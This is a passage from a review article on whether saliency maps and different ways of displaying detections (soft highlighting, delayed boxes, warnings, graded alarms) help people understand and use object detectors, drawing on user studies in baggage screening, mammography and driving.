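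The D-RISE paper's best evidence comes from an experiment with a known answer. The researchers added a coloured dot to one corner of the box around every fire hydrant and every stop sign in the training images, then trained YOLOv3 on the result. On normal images, the detector's average precision fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs (relative). When the researchers moved the dot onto an empty background, the detector could report a hydrant that was not there, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright corner, so a developer would have seen the problem before any false alarm occurred.

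This is good evidence that D-RISE can expose a shortcut, at least one as distinctive as a coloured dot. But Petsiuk and colleagues give examples rather than a success rate, and they knew what they were looking for. Real shortcuts may be spread across a whole scene, as when a detector expects boats on water, which would make them harder to recognise in a map.

Most maps also leave out whatever counted against a detection. ODAM, for instance, removes negative values. *BSED* (2023) shows both helpful and harmful areas using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. In one image, the box YOLOv5s drew around a cat was too large and included reflections from a nearby car. When the researchers masked a few pixels, the detector drew an accurate box.

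Changing the image in this way directly tests the explanation. Without such a test, people can easily read too much into a map. In *DExT*, Padmanabhan and colleagues examined a dog that EfficientDet-D0 had labelled a cat, and concluded from the map that the network had detected a long tail that was not there. The striped background may have suggested a tail, but they did not report removing the stripes to see whether the label changed. Engineers have time to run such tests, unlike screeners with a queue of passengers. Separate user studies are needed to establish whether people can use the maps at all.

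### No map for a missed object

ODAM explains an output of the detector, and an operator normally requests a map by selecting a box, so an object without a box has no map. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that D-RISE can also explain a hand-drawn box. When they drew one around a backpack that the detector had missed, the map was bright on its straps. This suggests that the network had picked up useful features and that the failure came later, for example during duplicate removal. If the map had shown nothing relevant, the network might never have learned to recognise such a backpack.

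Chen and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with objects that Grounding DINO had missed or given low scores. They supplied the correct box and class for each object, used each method to rank the areas of the image, and revealed the areas in that order. They checked whether the detector found the object when only part of the image was revealed.

| | Missed objects found, COCO | Missed objects found, rare classes |
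|---|---|---|
| VPS | 41% | 30% |
| D-RISE | 27% | 19% |
| ODAM | 14% | 5% |

In these cases, hiding part of the image helped the detector, which suggests that something in the hidden part, such as a corkboard behind the object, had interfered. But VPS tries many partial images and keeps the patches that raise the score of the correct answer, so some of its successes may show only that a long enough search can raise a doubtful candidate's score above the threshold. Even with VPS, more than half of the missed objects remained undetected.

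Engineers can also study misses without heat maps. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) identifies five ways a component of a detector can fail and cause a miss, and measures how often each occurred in Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. The causes differed significantly between standard photograph collections and images from robots. Engineers can use this analysis to find which component to repair, whereas they would have to guess from a bright patch on a backpack's straps.

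All these methods require someone to know the object is there. In the suitcase described at the start, the candidate for the second knife scored 0.41, below the threshold. An engineer who knew about the knife could ask for a map of that candidate and might learn why its score was low. The screener doesn't know about the knife and has no box to select.

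## Do saliency maps help people understand or predict a detector?

Even a faithful map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. An engineer who sees a bright patch on an umbrella rib might correctly predict that the detector will mistake other umbrellas for knives, or might learn nothing that applies beyond that one image. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict what the detector will do and checking their answers. Developers of saliency methods for detectors have instead mostly asked people which maps they prefer.

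### Which map looks better?

Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE with two detectors, YOLOv3 and the much less accurate YOLOv3-Tiny. They chose 242 objects that both had identified correctly, so that nobody could tell the detectors apart by their results. For each object, five people from a pool of 32 online workers compared the two detectors' saliency maps. The workers favoured YOLOv3's map in 50.2% of answers and YOLOv3-Tiny's in 27.4%.

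Zhao and Chan ran a similar test of ODAM with two versions of the detector FCOS that were closer in accuracy. People found the more accurate version's maps more trustworthy in 38.2% of answers and the other version's in 28.6%. In another test, 40 people ranked maps from four methods by how reasonably each explained the detection. They ranked ODAM first 53.8% of the time and D-RISE first 35.1% of the time.

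For their toolkit DExT, Padmanabhan and colleagues asked people about preference rather than trust, which they considered hard to evaluate precisely. The 52 participants compared pairs of maps of the same detection, and the researchers converted their answers into Elo ratings, as used to rank chess players. For the detector SSD, participants liked a smoothed version of Guided Backpropagation best. But in the team's later sanity checks, described above, SSD's maps still traced outlines when the network's weights were random, so this preference is not evidence that the maps were faithful.

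People can answer these questions without knowing anything about the detector. They may choose a map because it is tidy or falls neatly on the object, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. They may prefer the stronger detector's maps only because stronger detectors produce tidier ones. The preference was also weak. Excluding answers that favoured neither map, people chose the stronger detector about 65% of the time with D-RISE and 57% with ODAM, so one pair of maps would be a poor guide to which detector to buy.

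Trust ratings have the same weakness. Müller notes that saliency maps have often increased people's trust in an AI without improving their decisions. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods for explaining image classifiers with 166 people. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods, but Grad-CAM improved people's understanding of the model most, while Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores. A developer could therefore reach different conclusions about the same maps depending on the test.

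Zhao and Chan set one task with right and wrong answers, in which people looked at a saliency map of a crowded scene and had to work out which person the detector had found. They were right 94% of the time with ODAM, 61% with D-RISE and 14% with Grad-CAM. This is good evidence that ODAM's maps are specific to one object, but an operator who can see the bounding box already knows which object the detector has found.

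### Predicting a driving detector

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, tested whether maps help people predict an object detector's behaviour. They recruited 68 people aged 18 to 30 from a university and used YOLOv5s, a fast detector, on unusual driving scenes. Participants did two simulation tasks before and after training:

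- **Forward simulation.** Participants saw a scene with every real vehicle outlined. They clicked on the vehicles they thought the detector would find, and on anything else they thought it would wrongly mark.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** Participants saw a vehicle that the detector had found, and then the same image with a block of random noise over about a twentieth of the vehicle's box. They judged whether the detector's output would change.

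The training used 32 other images, with green boxes for the detector's hits, blue for its misses and red for its false alarms. One randomly chosen group saw only these boxes. The other could also switch to saliency maps made with FullGrad-CAM++, a method related to Grad-CAM that makes a separate map for each object. Everyone then repeated the two tasks with new images.

| What participants had to predict | Change after training | Extra benefit from maps |
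|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Found more of them | None detected |
| Which vehicles the detector would find and which it would miss | No significant change | None detected |
| The effect of covering part of a vehicle | More accurate | None detected |
| The detector's overall performance | Different, but no more accurate | None detected |

The lack of improvement on misses matters most for safety. It helps a driver to foresee that the car will mistake a road sign for a vehicle, but a driver who can't foresee that it will overlook a lorry is in much greater danger. Qi and colleagues had expected maps to help less with misses, because a map normally explains a detection and a missed object has none. The blue boxes showed participants which vehicles the detector had missed, but 32 example images were not enough for them to work out which ones it would miss next.

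The improvement on false alarms is hard to interpret because the researchers measured accuracy as the share of the detector's false alarms that participants predicted, with no penalty for clicking on things the detector would have ignored. Participants also guessed more false alarms after training, which would raise the score even without better judgment. Practice may also explain some of the improvement on both tasks, because no group repeated them without training.

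The group without maps also had much more information than an ordinary operator does, because the coloured boxes revealed every mistake. The experiment therefore shows that maps added little to such a display, but it doesn't show that people would learn as much from ordinary boxes.

### Why the maps may have added nothing

Qi and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes and suggest that people were already looking at the features the detector used. During training, the two groups looked at similar places. The group with maps moved their eyes slightly more consistently, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

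The researchers compared where people looked with what the detector used by turning eye movements into heat maps and running the deletion test on them, starting with the parts of the image that people had looked at most. These heat maps did about as well as the saliency maps. Both kinds also tended to do well on the same images, with a correlation of 0.79 in the forward task and 0.53 in the counterfactual one. If people can already guess that a detector uses a car's wheels and outline, they learn nothing new from a saliency map that highlights those parts.

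This explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory, and two maps can have the same deletion score but mark different parts of a vehicle. The correlation might partly reflect the images, since the detector's confidence may drop easily on some images whichever pixels are removed. In the forward task, outlines around every vehicle also showed people where to look.

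The bounding box may be another reason, because it already shows which part of the image the label came from, and that is most of what a saliency map shows about a classifier. A map could still show something unexpected, as with the skis and their poles, but this may have been rare with cars, buses and lorries.

The maps may have had a modest effect, helpful or harmful, even though the experiment found no significant one. The researchers had calculated that 34 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference in how much the groups improved. But even with 68 people split evenly, the margin of error on that difference is about half a standard deviation in either direction. The experiment also covered only one detector and one saliency method. An engineer who studied maps for weeks, or used them on a detector with an unusual pattern of behavior, might learn more.

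### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People typically notice it when they try to explain step by step how a zip or a flush toilet works and get stuck.

Saliency maps could easily produce the same feeling. An engineer who looks at ten maps, each bright on a knife's blade, may conclude that the detector "recognises blades" and treat this as a rule for the whole system, though it is based on only ten knives that the detector found. The engineer still would not know how much of a blade has to be visible, or whether a shadow across it would cause a miss. Qi and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021) in which people overestimated how much they had learned about a whole system from explanations of individual decisions.

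Qi and colleagues see a similar illusion in their own results. Before training, participants expected the detector to do about as well as they had done themselves. After training, their estimates changed but were no closer to its real performance. Participants whose eye movements became more varied made the largest changes to their estimates of how many of the detector's boxes would be right, and their new estimates tended to be less accurate.

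But these results show only that people's beliefs changed without becoming more accurate. To demonstrate an illusion of understanding, the researchers would also have needed to ask participants how well they thought they understood the detector. A simple test would have people rate their understanding after seeing the maps, predict the detector's output on 20 new images, see their score, and rate their understanding again. A much lower second rating would be good evidence of an illusion.

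### Predicting an image classifier

Studies of image classifiers have found more benefit, though often a small one. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples that showed what the classifier had got right, missed or wrongly reported. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each example, but nobody saw one for the photograph they had to judge.

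People shown saliency maps predicted the classifier's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing the classifier's scores made no significant difference.

The researchers published the accuracy of all participants combined for different kinds of photograph. For photographs the classifier got wrong, they also published the accuracy of participants who saw saliency maps. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these if the groups were the same size.

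| What the classifier did | Correct predictions without maps | Correct predictions with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the animal | About 79% | About 80% |
| Reported an animal that was not there | About 45% | 49% |
| Missed the animal | About 30% | 44% |

The maps' whole benefit seems to have come from photographs the classifier got wrong, but even with maps, people predicted its mistakes no better than chance. Participants predicted that the classifier would be right 67% of the time, when it was right on only 43% of the photographs. The maps may have helped mainly by reducing this overoptimism. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to compare kinds of mistake, and each participant saw only four photographs of each kind.

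The apparent gain on misses contrasts with the driving experiment, which found no improvement. People may have learned from the maps of successes which features the classifier needed, and then noticed when a photograph lacked them. That would be harder in a cluttered street scene with several vehicles. The maps of missed animals are unlikely to have produced the gain, because they usually highlighted very little.

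Maps also changed what people thought the classifier was using. Of the features named by people who saw maps, 84% were parts of the animal or things close to it, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 55% for people who did not see maps. People without maps more often mentioned colour and background. Focusing on the animal and its surroundings could be a drawback, because poor contrast or lighting can also cause errors, and a heat map cannot mark a property of the whole image. People with maps were not significantly more confident in their predictions, so there was no sign in this experiment that maps gave them a false sense of understanding.

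### Some kinds of mistake are easier to explain

Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, showed that the same maps can be useful for one problem and useless for another. They ran an experiment with 1,150 online participants and three classifiers:

- One sorted huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- One sorted leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, using a strategy participants did not know.
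- One sorted everyday photographs, half of which it got wrong.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some also saw saliency maps while they studied, but nobody saw maps during the test. A control group saw heat maps that marked whatever stood out in the image and were unrelated to the classifier, in case any colourful picture would make people pay more attention. The table shows the average share of correct predictions across the three sessions.

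| What people saw while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM map | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad map | 74% | 85% | 56% |

Grad-CAM helped people a great deal when the classifier was relying on the background. A map that is bright on the snow and dark on the dog shows that the classifier is using the snow, and people can easily apply the rule "snow means wolf" to a new picture. Maps also helped people learn which leaf features the classifier used. On the everyday photographs, none of the six methods tested helped more than having no map.

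The failures on everyday photographs were probably harder to explain by pointing to a part of the image. If a classifier confuses two similar species of fox, the map is likely to be bright on the fox whether the classifier is right or wrong. It shows that the classifier relied on the fox, but not which detail of the fox caused the error. The same problem may arise when a detector mistakes a hairdryer for a pistol, because the map will highlight the barrel-shaped part that both objects have.

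The usual tests of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people, so a developer who picks the method with the best deletion score cannot be sure that its maps will be the most useful to people.

### Deciding whether to accept a label

Operators usually need to judge whether the AI is right, which is different from predicting its output. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 members of the public photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked them to decide whether each label was correct. One group saw only this information, while each of the other groups also saw either one of three kinds of heat map or three similar photographs from the training data.

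The researchers chose an even mix of photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, photographs it had mislabelled, and photographs they had altered slightly to make it mislabel them. About two-thirds of the labels were therefore wrong.

| Shown with the label and score | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
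| Map of the most prominent object, made without using the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday objects, the three heat maps did not differ significantly from one another, even though one of them contained no information about the classifier. For dog breeds, which most people do not know well, participants did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar photographs than with the score alone. A map over a dog's body looks like support for the label but doesn't help someone who can't tell the two breeds apart. Participants tended to accept more labels, including wrong ones, when they saw an explanation.

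For everyday objects, heat maps look more helpful if the altered photographs are left out and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs. People with heat maps were then right about 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 85% for people with the score alone. But one of the maps that helped was made without the classifier, so the gain may have come from drawing attention to the main object rather than from explaining the classifier's decision.

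For dog breeds, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed score was right 81% of the time. People who saw the score did worse than this rule, with or without a heat map. Showing them similar photographs raised their accuracy to 83%, presumably because they could compare the dog with dogs of the suggested breed.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether well-placed maps led to better decisions. For photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, people's accuracy had correlations of −0.12 to 0.22 with three measures of how well the map fell on the object, including the pointing game. A saliency method that scores well on the pointing game may therefore do little to help people decide whether to accept or reject a label.

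### Why the results disagree

Müller's review of 68 studies explains many of these contradictions. Of the 47 studies that compared showing a map with showing no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found a harm in at least one, and 70% found no effect in at least one. These add up to more than 100% because a single study could find all three. The percentages don't measure how large the effects were, so they can't show whether maps help on balance.

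Müller argues that a map helps when a task depends on knowing where the AI is looking. The pattern across tasks broadly supports this.

| What people have to do | Usual effect of maps |
|---|---|
| Notice that the AI relies on the wrong thing | Helpful |
| Learn how the AI tells similar classes apart | Helpful, in a few studies |
| Work out why the AI confuses similar classes | Not helpful |
| Classify everyday images | No convincing benefit |
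| Classify medical or sonar images, as experts | Usually not helpful |
| Learn to recognise unfamiliar categories themselves | Helpful |

Saliency maps tend to help people predict what an AI will do when it is wrong, and to help them judge an image themselves when the AI is right. One likely reason is that people assume an AI will get an image right if they find it easy, and a map that highlights the wrong part of the image can correct that assumption. But when people judge the image themselves, such a map may draw their attention to the wrong place. In one medical study in the review, maps made experts more accurate when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

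This pattern has exceptions, such as studies in which maps led people to accept wrong answers. Müller is also more cautious in the abstract of the 2025 journal version than in the earlier one. Müller writes there that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, but does not link wrong answers to one kind of task and right answers to the other.

Two of the review's findings suggest that people often make little use of what a map contains. The choice of saliency method mattered less than Müller had expected, and performance usually changed little when researchers distorted maps or moved them to irrelevant areas. In one study, well-placed maps made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. A better saliency method would not help much in such cases, because the problem is how people respond to a map that looks reasonable.

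The review contains little evidence on searching for targets, which is the main job of many people who use detectors. Müller excluded studies of that task because they compared an AI with maps to no AI, so any benefit could have come from the AI's advice alone. Müller still thinks maps might help with search, since correct marks are known to help people find things. But a bounding box is also such a mark, and it takes less computation to produce.

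Many of the studies were weak. Only about half reported any statistical analysis, and only 9% used experts in the kind of image involved. Müller also had to judge what each task demanded of people, so another reviewer might have sorted some studies differently.

### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

Saliency maps have the strongest support as a way to find hidden shortcuts, but in most experiments the shortcut was easy to see once a map had marked it. Engineers checking a new detector do not know which shortcut to look for, or whether there is one.

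Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether several kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, would reveal a model's shortcut to someone who did not know about it. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they trained image classifiers to depend on artificial cues, so they knew which models used a shortcut and what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for a cue such as a blurred background, which has no distinct shape for a map to highlight. Saliency maps could also suggest that a model depended on a cue when it did not.

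The maps still somewhat influenced people's judgments. According to Müller, participants who saw maps in this study and an earlier one from the same group were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale and more willing to recommend a normal one. But they did not reject the biased models altogether. For an airport security detector, a slightly lower rating might not stop its release.

This is consistent with the success with huskies and wolves, and with D-RISE's on the coloured dots, because snow and dots are visible things in a particular place. A detector might instead depend on the brightness or sharpness that one make of scanner gives its images. That would affect every pixel, and a map would probably still be bright on the knife. An engineer could find such a shortcut more directly by testing the detector on images from another scanner.

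Müller also reviewed interviews with AI developers, who found maps useful for forming and testing ideas about what had gone wrong. But the interviews suggest a further risk, because some developers settled on an apparent problem after only a few examples and stopped looking for other problems, much as a screener may stop searching after finding one suspicious object.

### Clinicians and a biased AI

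If saliency maps could show users that an AI relies on a shortcut, they might also protect users from its bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised experiment with 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

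| Help from AI | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The maps should have helped clinicians notice the bias, because a biased model's map could highlight areas of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

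These models scored whole X-rays instead of drawing boxes, and the clinicians were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to notice a map in an odd place. The true benefit could also be larger than the measured one, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate with the biased AI than with no AI.

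## Which ways of displaying detections reduce the errors?

Heat maps gave clinicians little protection against a biased AI, and boxes can lead people to overlook anything without a box. Researchers have therefore tried changing how a detection looks, when it appears, what message comes with it and who makes the final decision. Most of these changes target particular errors, and several make a different error more likely.

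| Error | Changes meant to reduce it |
|---|---|
| Missing a target that has no box | Highlighting that also shows low-scoring areas; boxes that appear after a first look |
| Missing a target because a box marks something else | Less eye-catching marks; boxes that appear after a first look; warnings |
| Accepting a wrong box | Boxes on request; warnings; graded alarms |
| Dismissing a correct box | Firmer wording; a compulsory search of every marked bag |

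Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, so the results are weaker evidence about trained operators.

### Tinting the image instead of drawing boxes

Soft highlighting removes the threshold that hides low-scoring candidates. The software tints the image more strongly where the score is higher. In the suitcase described at the start, the second knife scored 0.41 and had no box, but soft highlighting would have given it a moderate tint. The result looks like a saliency map, but it shows where a target is likely to be, not which parts of the image influenced the score.

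In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) asked online workers to find McDonald's restaurants in grey satellite photographs. A neural network scored every small patch of each photograph. With soft highlighting, the amount of red on a patch depended on its score. The other version marked places that scored above 0.5 with red squares. A photograph typically had about six squares, but never more than one restaurant.

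Two groups of 90 people each searched 36 photographs, two-thirds of which contained a restaurant. One group could try again after a wrong click, while the other gave a single answer.

| | No aid | Boxes | Soft highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, several tries | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Time spent on photographs without a restaurant, several tries | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |

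Soft highlighting helped even when the network did poorly. The network scored about a quarter of the restaurants below 0.5, so these had no box. When people had several tries, they found more of these restaurants with soft highlighting than with boxes or no aid. Boxes did not measurably reduce the number of unboxed restaurants people found, unlike in the mammogram experiment, where people found fewer unmarked cancers of one kind.

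The main drawback was that people took almost two seconds longer to decide that a photograph had no restaurant. In the single-answer experiment, both aids also led to more false alarms than no aid, with no significant difference between them. Sensitivity (d′) averaged 2.60 with soft highlighting, 2.45 with boxes and 2.07 without an aid. The difference between the two aids was just short of statistical significance. The network alone scored about 2.2 when set to the same false-alarm rate as the participants, so people with either aid did better than the network or people working alone.

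However, the experiments did not separate the benefit of grading from the benefit of showing more candidates, because the boxes hid every candidate that scored below 0.5 and the tint did not. Boxes with a lower threshold would also have marked some of these weaker candidates, though with more clutter.

Highlighting unrelated to the targets may do harm. In a simpler test by Kneusel and Mozer, 31 people looked for the digit 2 among 100 handwritten digits, and random shading seemed to make them find fewer 2s than no shading. The researchers did not test experts in any of their experiments. Baggage screening would also need a different design, because X-ray scanners already use colour to distinguish materials, and a red tint could hide that information.

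### Glows, padding and blur

A less eye-catching mark might leave people more attention for the rest of the scene. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) reports a test of this idea with 40 active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality. They had to classify an approaching figure as friend or enemy by its camouflage and report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each soldier did the task with a yellow box around the figure, with a soft yellow glow, and with no aid. With either aid, the software also wrongly highlighted about a third of the civilians in the street.

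Neither mark clearly changed how soon the soldiers looked at the figure, how often they misclassified it or how often they noticed the civilian in the window. The soldiers found the task more frustrating with the glow (average rating 45) than with the box (38) or no aid (36). Several also reported eye discomfort, perhaps because the grainy glow seemed to flicker as the figure moved.

The soldiers may have needed little help. The figure always came from one of four places, and the soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows. The software marked the approaching figure every time, so the experiment could not show how either mark affects the search for a target that the software misses. It also did not test graded visibility, because the glow's strength did not depend on a confidence score.

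A tight outline can clutter an object's edges, where people may need to see its shape. In a study of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, people did better when the outline left some space around an animal that was hard to see. Coloured outlines and blurring everything outside the box both directed people's attention effectively.

*Effects of Clutter and Cueing Methods in AI-supported Visual Search* (Boursier, 2026) compared bounding boxes with blurring the background in a test of 20 people searching aerial images. The two methods worked equally well in simple scenes. In cluttered scenes, blurring the background made people faster and reduced their mental workload.

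Blur has these benefits when the detector has marked the right place. When the detector has missed something, blur could be dangerous because it removes the detail people need to find it. Someone sorting wildlife photographs may accept that risk, but a baggage screener could not. A button that removed the blur would help only if screeners used it, and they might not, because people tend to stop searching early once they have checked a marked object.

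### The same heat map drawn three ways

The way designers draw a saliency map affects whether people think it fits the object. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested this with 90 people and Grad-CAM maps from an image classifier. One group saw heat maps, another saw contour lines like those on a walking map, and a third saw masks that divided the image into important and unimportant areas. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the same saliency map with different settings, such as a higher or lower cut-off, and chose all those that matched the object.

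People accepted more versions when the map overlapped the object better, and this effect was stronger for heat maps and contours than for masks. People seem to have used the extra detail in the heat maps and contours, for example by ignoring faint areas beside the object.

People also accepted more versions when the map spread beyond the object (3.6 of nine on average) than when it covered too little of it (2.4). When the map spread too far, they accepted 4.2 versions drawn as contours, 3.9 as heat maps and 2.6 as masks.

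This tolerance could keep viewers from noticing that a classifier relies on a shortcut. If a classifier uses both a dog and the snow around it, the map will spread onto the snow, and a viewer might accept it because it covers the dog. A mask might make the spread harder to ignore, but changing its cut-off could remove the snow from view. Zhao and colleagues measured only how well people thought the maps fitted, so we don't know whether any of the three drawings would help people catch a wrong label. They also chose maps whose fit was debatable, and the drawing probably matters less when a map is clearly right or wrong.

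### Boxes that appear after a first look

If boxes appear only after the operator has finished searching, they cannot cut the search short. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports that Trafton Drew and colleagues at the University of Utah tested a display based on this idea. In their first experiment, 30 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. When ordinary marks appeared with the image, students were much less likely to find targets that the software had missed. The effect was larger when 10% of images contained a target than when 50% did.

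In the second experiment, 31 other students saw the software's assessment only after selecting a suspicious spot. The software's misses no longer affected their performance. The aid gave a small benefit when targets were rare but none when they were common. Such a display can help an operator judge something they have already noticed, but it can't point out a target they have overlooked, which is one of the main advantages of a box.

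People may also make little use of help they have to request. In a 2022 laboratory study, students searched 1,000 mammograms, 10% of which had a cancer pasted in, with boxes that appeared at once. In another session, they searched 1,000 with boxes they could request after giving a first answer, which they did on only 34% of images. The 19 students in the analysis missed 32% of cancers with boxes on request and 26% with immediate boxes, but their false-alarm rate was lower with boxes on request (17%, compared with 30%).

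A second experiment made the check compulsory for 20 students, who gave an answer, were shown any box there was, and then answered again. They missed 21% of cancers this way and 29% when boxes appeared immediately, with no significant difference in false alarms.

Delaying the boxes helped students when a box was in the wrong place, but did not significantly help when a cancer had no box. Students also missed 11% of correctly marked cancers with delayed boxes, compared with 6% with immediate ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

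A delay may therefore suit a poor detector better than a good one. The overall miss rates seem to give equal weight to correct, misplaced and absent boxes. If so, the delay increased misses by 5 percentage points when the box was correct and reduced them by an average of about 14.5 points otherwise. With a detector that correctly marked a share m of cancers, and errors split evenly between misplaced and absent boxes, the two effects would cancel out when

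5m = 14.5(1 − m), or m ≈ 74%.

If a detector marked 90% of cancers correctly, students would miss more cancers overall with delayed boxes. Radiologists might respond differently, since they would probably search more thoroughly than the students, who gave their first answer after only 1.3 seconds on average.

The evidence from professionals is mixed. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2004), described by Kneusel and Mozer, marks made radiologists perform worse when shown with the image, but had little effect when shown after a first reading. In Gommers's more recent experiment, described earlier, radiologists were almost equally accurate overall whether marks appeared immediately or on request.

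Operators might also search less carefully if they know that boxes will follow. In a 2019 eye-tracking experiment, people who expected marks covered less of the image during their first look than people who expected none. A compulsory second look also takes time, which could be a serious problem at a busy checkpoint.

### Warning people that boxes can be wrong

Warnings are easy to add, but a mild one may not reduce errors. A 2023 study tested warnings in three experiments on mammograms, each with 40 people. In the first experiment, half of the participants read that boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that a wrong box was likely to make them miss one. The two groups performed about equally well.

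The second experiment used much stronger messages. One group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and that participants should use them. The other group read that the boxes were often wrong and that participants should ignore them. Half of the images contained a cancer.

People with the strong warning missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and were less likely to report a cancer because of a false box. They did not miss significantly more cancers when the box was correct, probably because a red box is hard to ignore even when someone tries. But the warning did not significantly reduce misses when a cancer had no box.

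In a repeat of the experiment with cancers in only 10% of images, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer significantly affected misses. Warnings may therefore do little to prevent missed targets at a checkpoint, where targets are much rarer.

None of the experiments had a group with neutral instructions, so the difference could have arisen because praise for the boxes made one group too trusting, rather than because the warning made the other more careful. The warning was also unrealistic, since an employer who had bought a detector would have little reason to tell staff to ignore it. A more realistic warning might explain which objects the detector tends to miss, but the experiments did not test one. They also did not include radiologists.

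### Messages about the whole image

Some systems classify the whole image without marking a location. A 2024 experiment tested whether this would reduce over-reliance, since a message beside a mammogram cannot draw attention to a particular harmless area. The 152 participants, all from a university's research pool, each viewed 300 mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. The message was correct for two-thirds of the images with a cancer and two-thirds of those without.

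Two of the four versions used firm wording ("Cancer Present") and two used cautious wording ("Cancer Likely"). In each pair, one version showed a message only when the system suspected cancer, and the other also showed "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on every remaining image.

People still relied on the system too much. Overall, they missed more cancers in images the system had not flagged than in images it had, and they gave more false alarms when it had wrongly flagged an image. The difference in misses was larger when every image had a message. Showing "no threat found" on every unmarked bag could therefore make missed weapons more likely than showing nothing.

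The effect of wording was less clear. The gap was smaller with "likely" than with "present", but people missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared only on flagged images. False alarms did not differ significantly between the four versions. Cautious wording may have made people rely less on the message whether it was right or wrong. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on flagged images, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which the researchers could not explain.

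A designer who measured only over-reliance would have chosen the cautious wording, even though another version led to fewer misses. Every group received messages, so the study cannot show whether even the best version was better than no aid.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm tells the operator how sure the system is about the whole image. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared a graded alarm with a simple one in a simulated subway checkpoint. Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and analysed data from 18, six at each level of system accuracy (70%, 80% and 90%). Each student judged 100 X-ray images with each type of alarm and had 9 seconds per image. Three in ten images contained a knife, gun or other forbidden item.

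The simple alarm showed either "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Both marked any item the system detected with a red rectangle. The table, calculated from the experiment's settings, shows what each message meant at 90% accuracy.

| Alarm | Message | Images out of 100 | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Danger | 34 | 79% |
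| Simple | Safe | 66 | 5% |
| Graded | Danger | 27 | 89% |
| Graded | Warning | 7 | 43% |
| Graded | Possible safe | 9 | 22% |
| Graded | Safe | 57 | 2% |

At 90% accuracy, students did significantly worse with the graded alarm than with the simple one, even though they could have got exactly the same advice from it by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Sensitivity averaged 1.87 with the graded alarm, compared with about 2.84 with the simple alarm and 2.56 for the system alone.

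Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion and stress without adding much useful information. They did add some, since an image marked "Possible safe" was about 13 times as likely to contain a forbidden item as one marked "Safe", but the students apparently could not use it well. The messages did not include percentages, so a student might have given "Warning" too much or too little weight.

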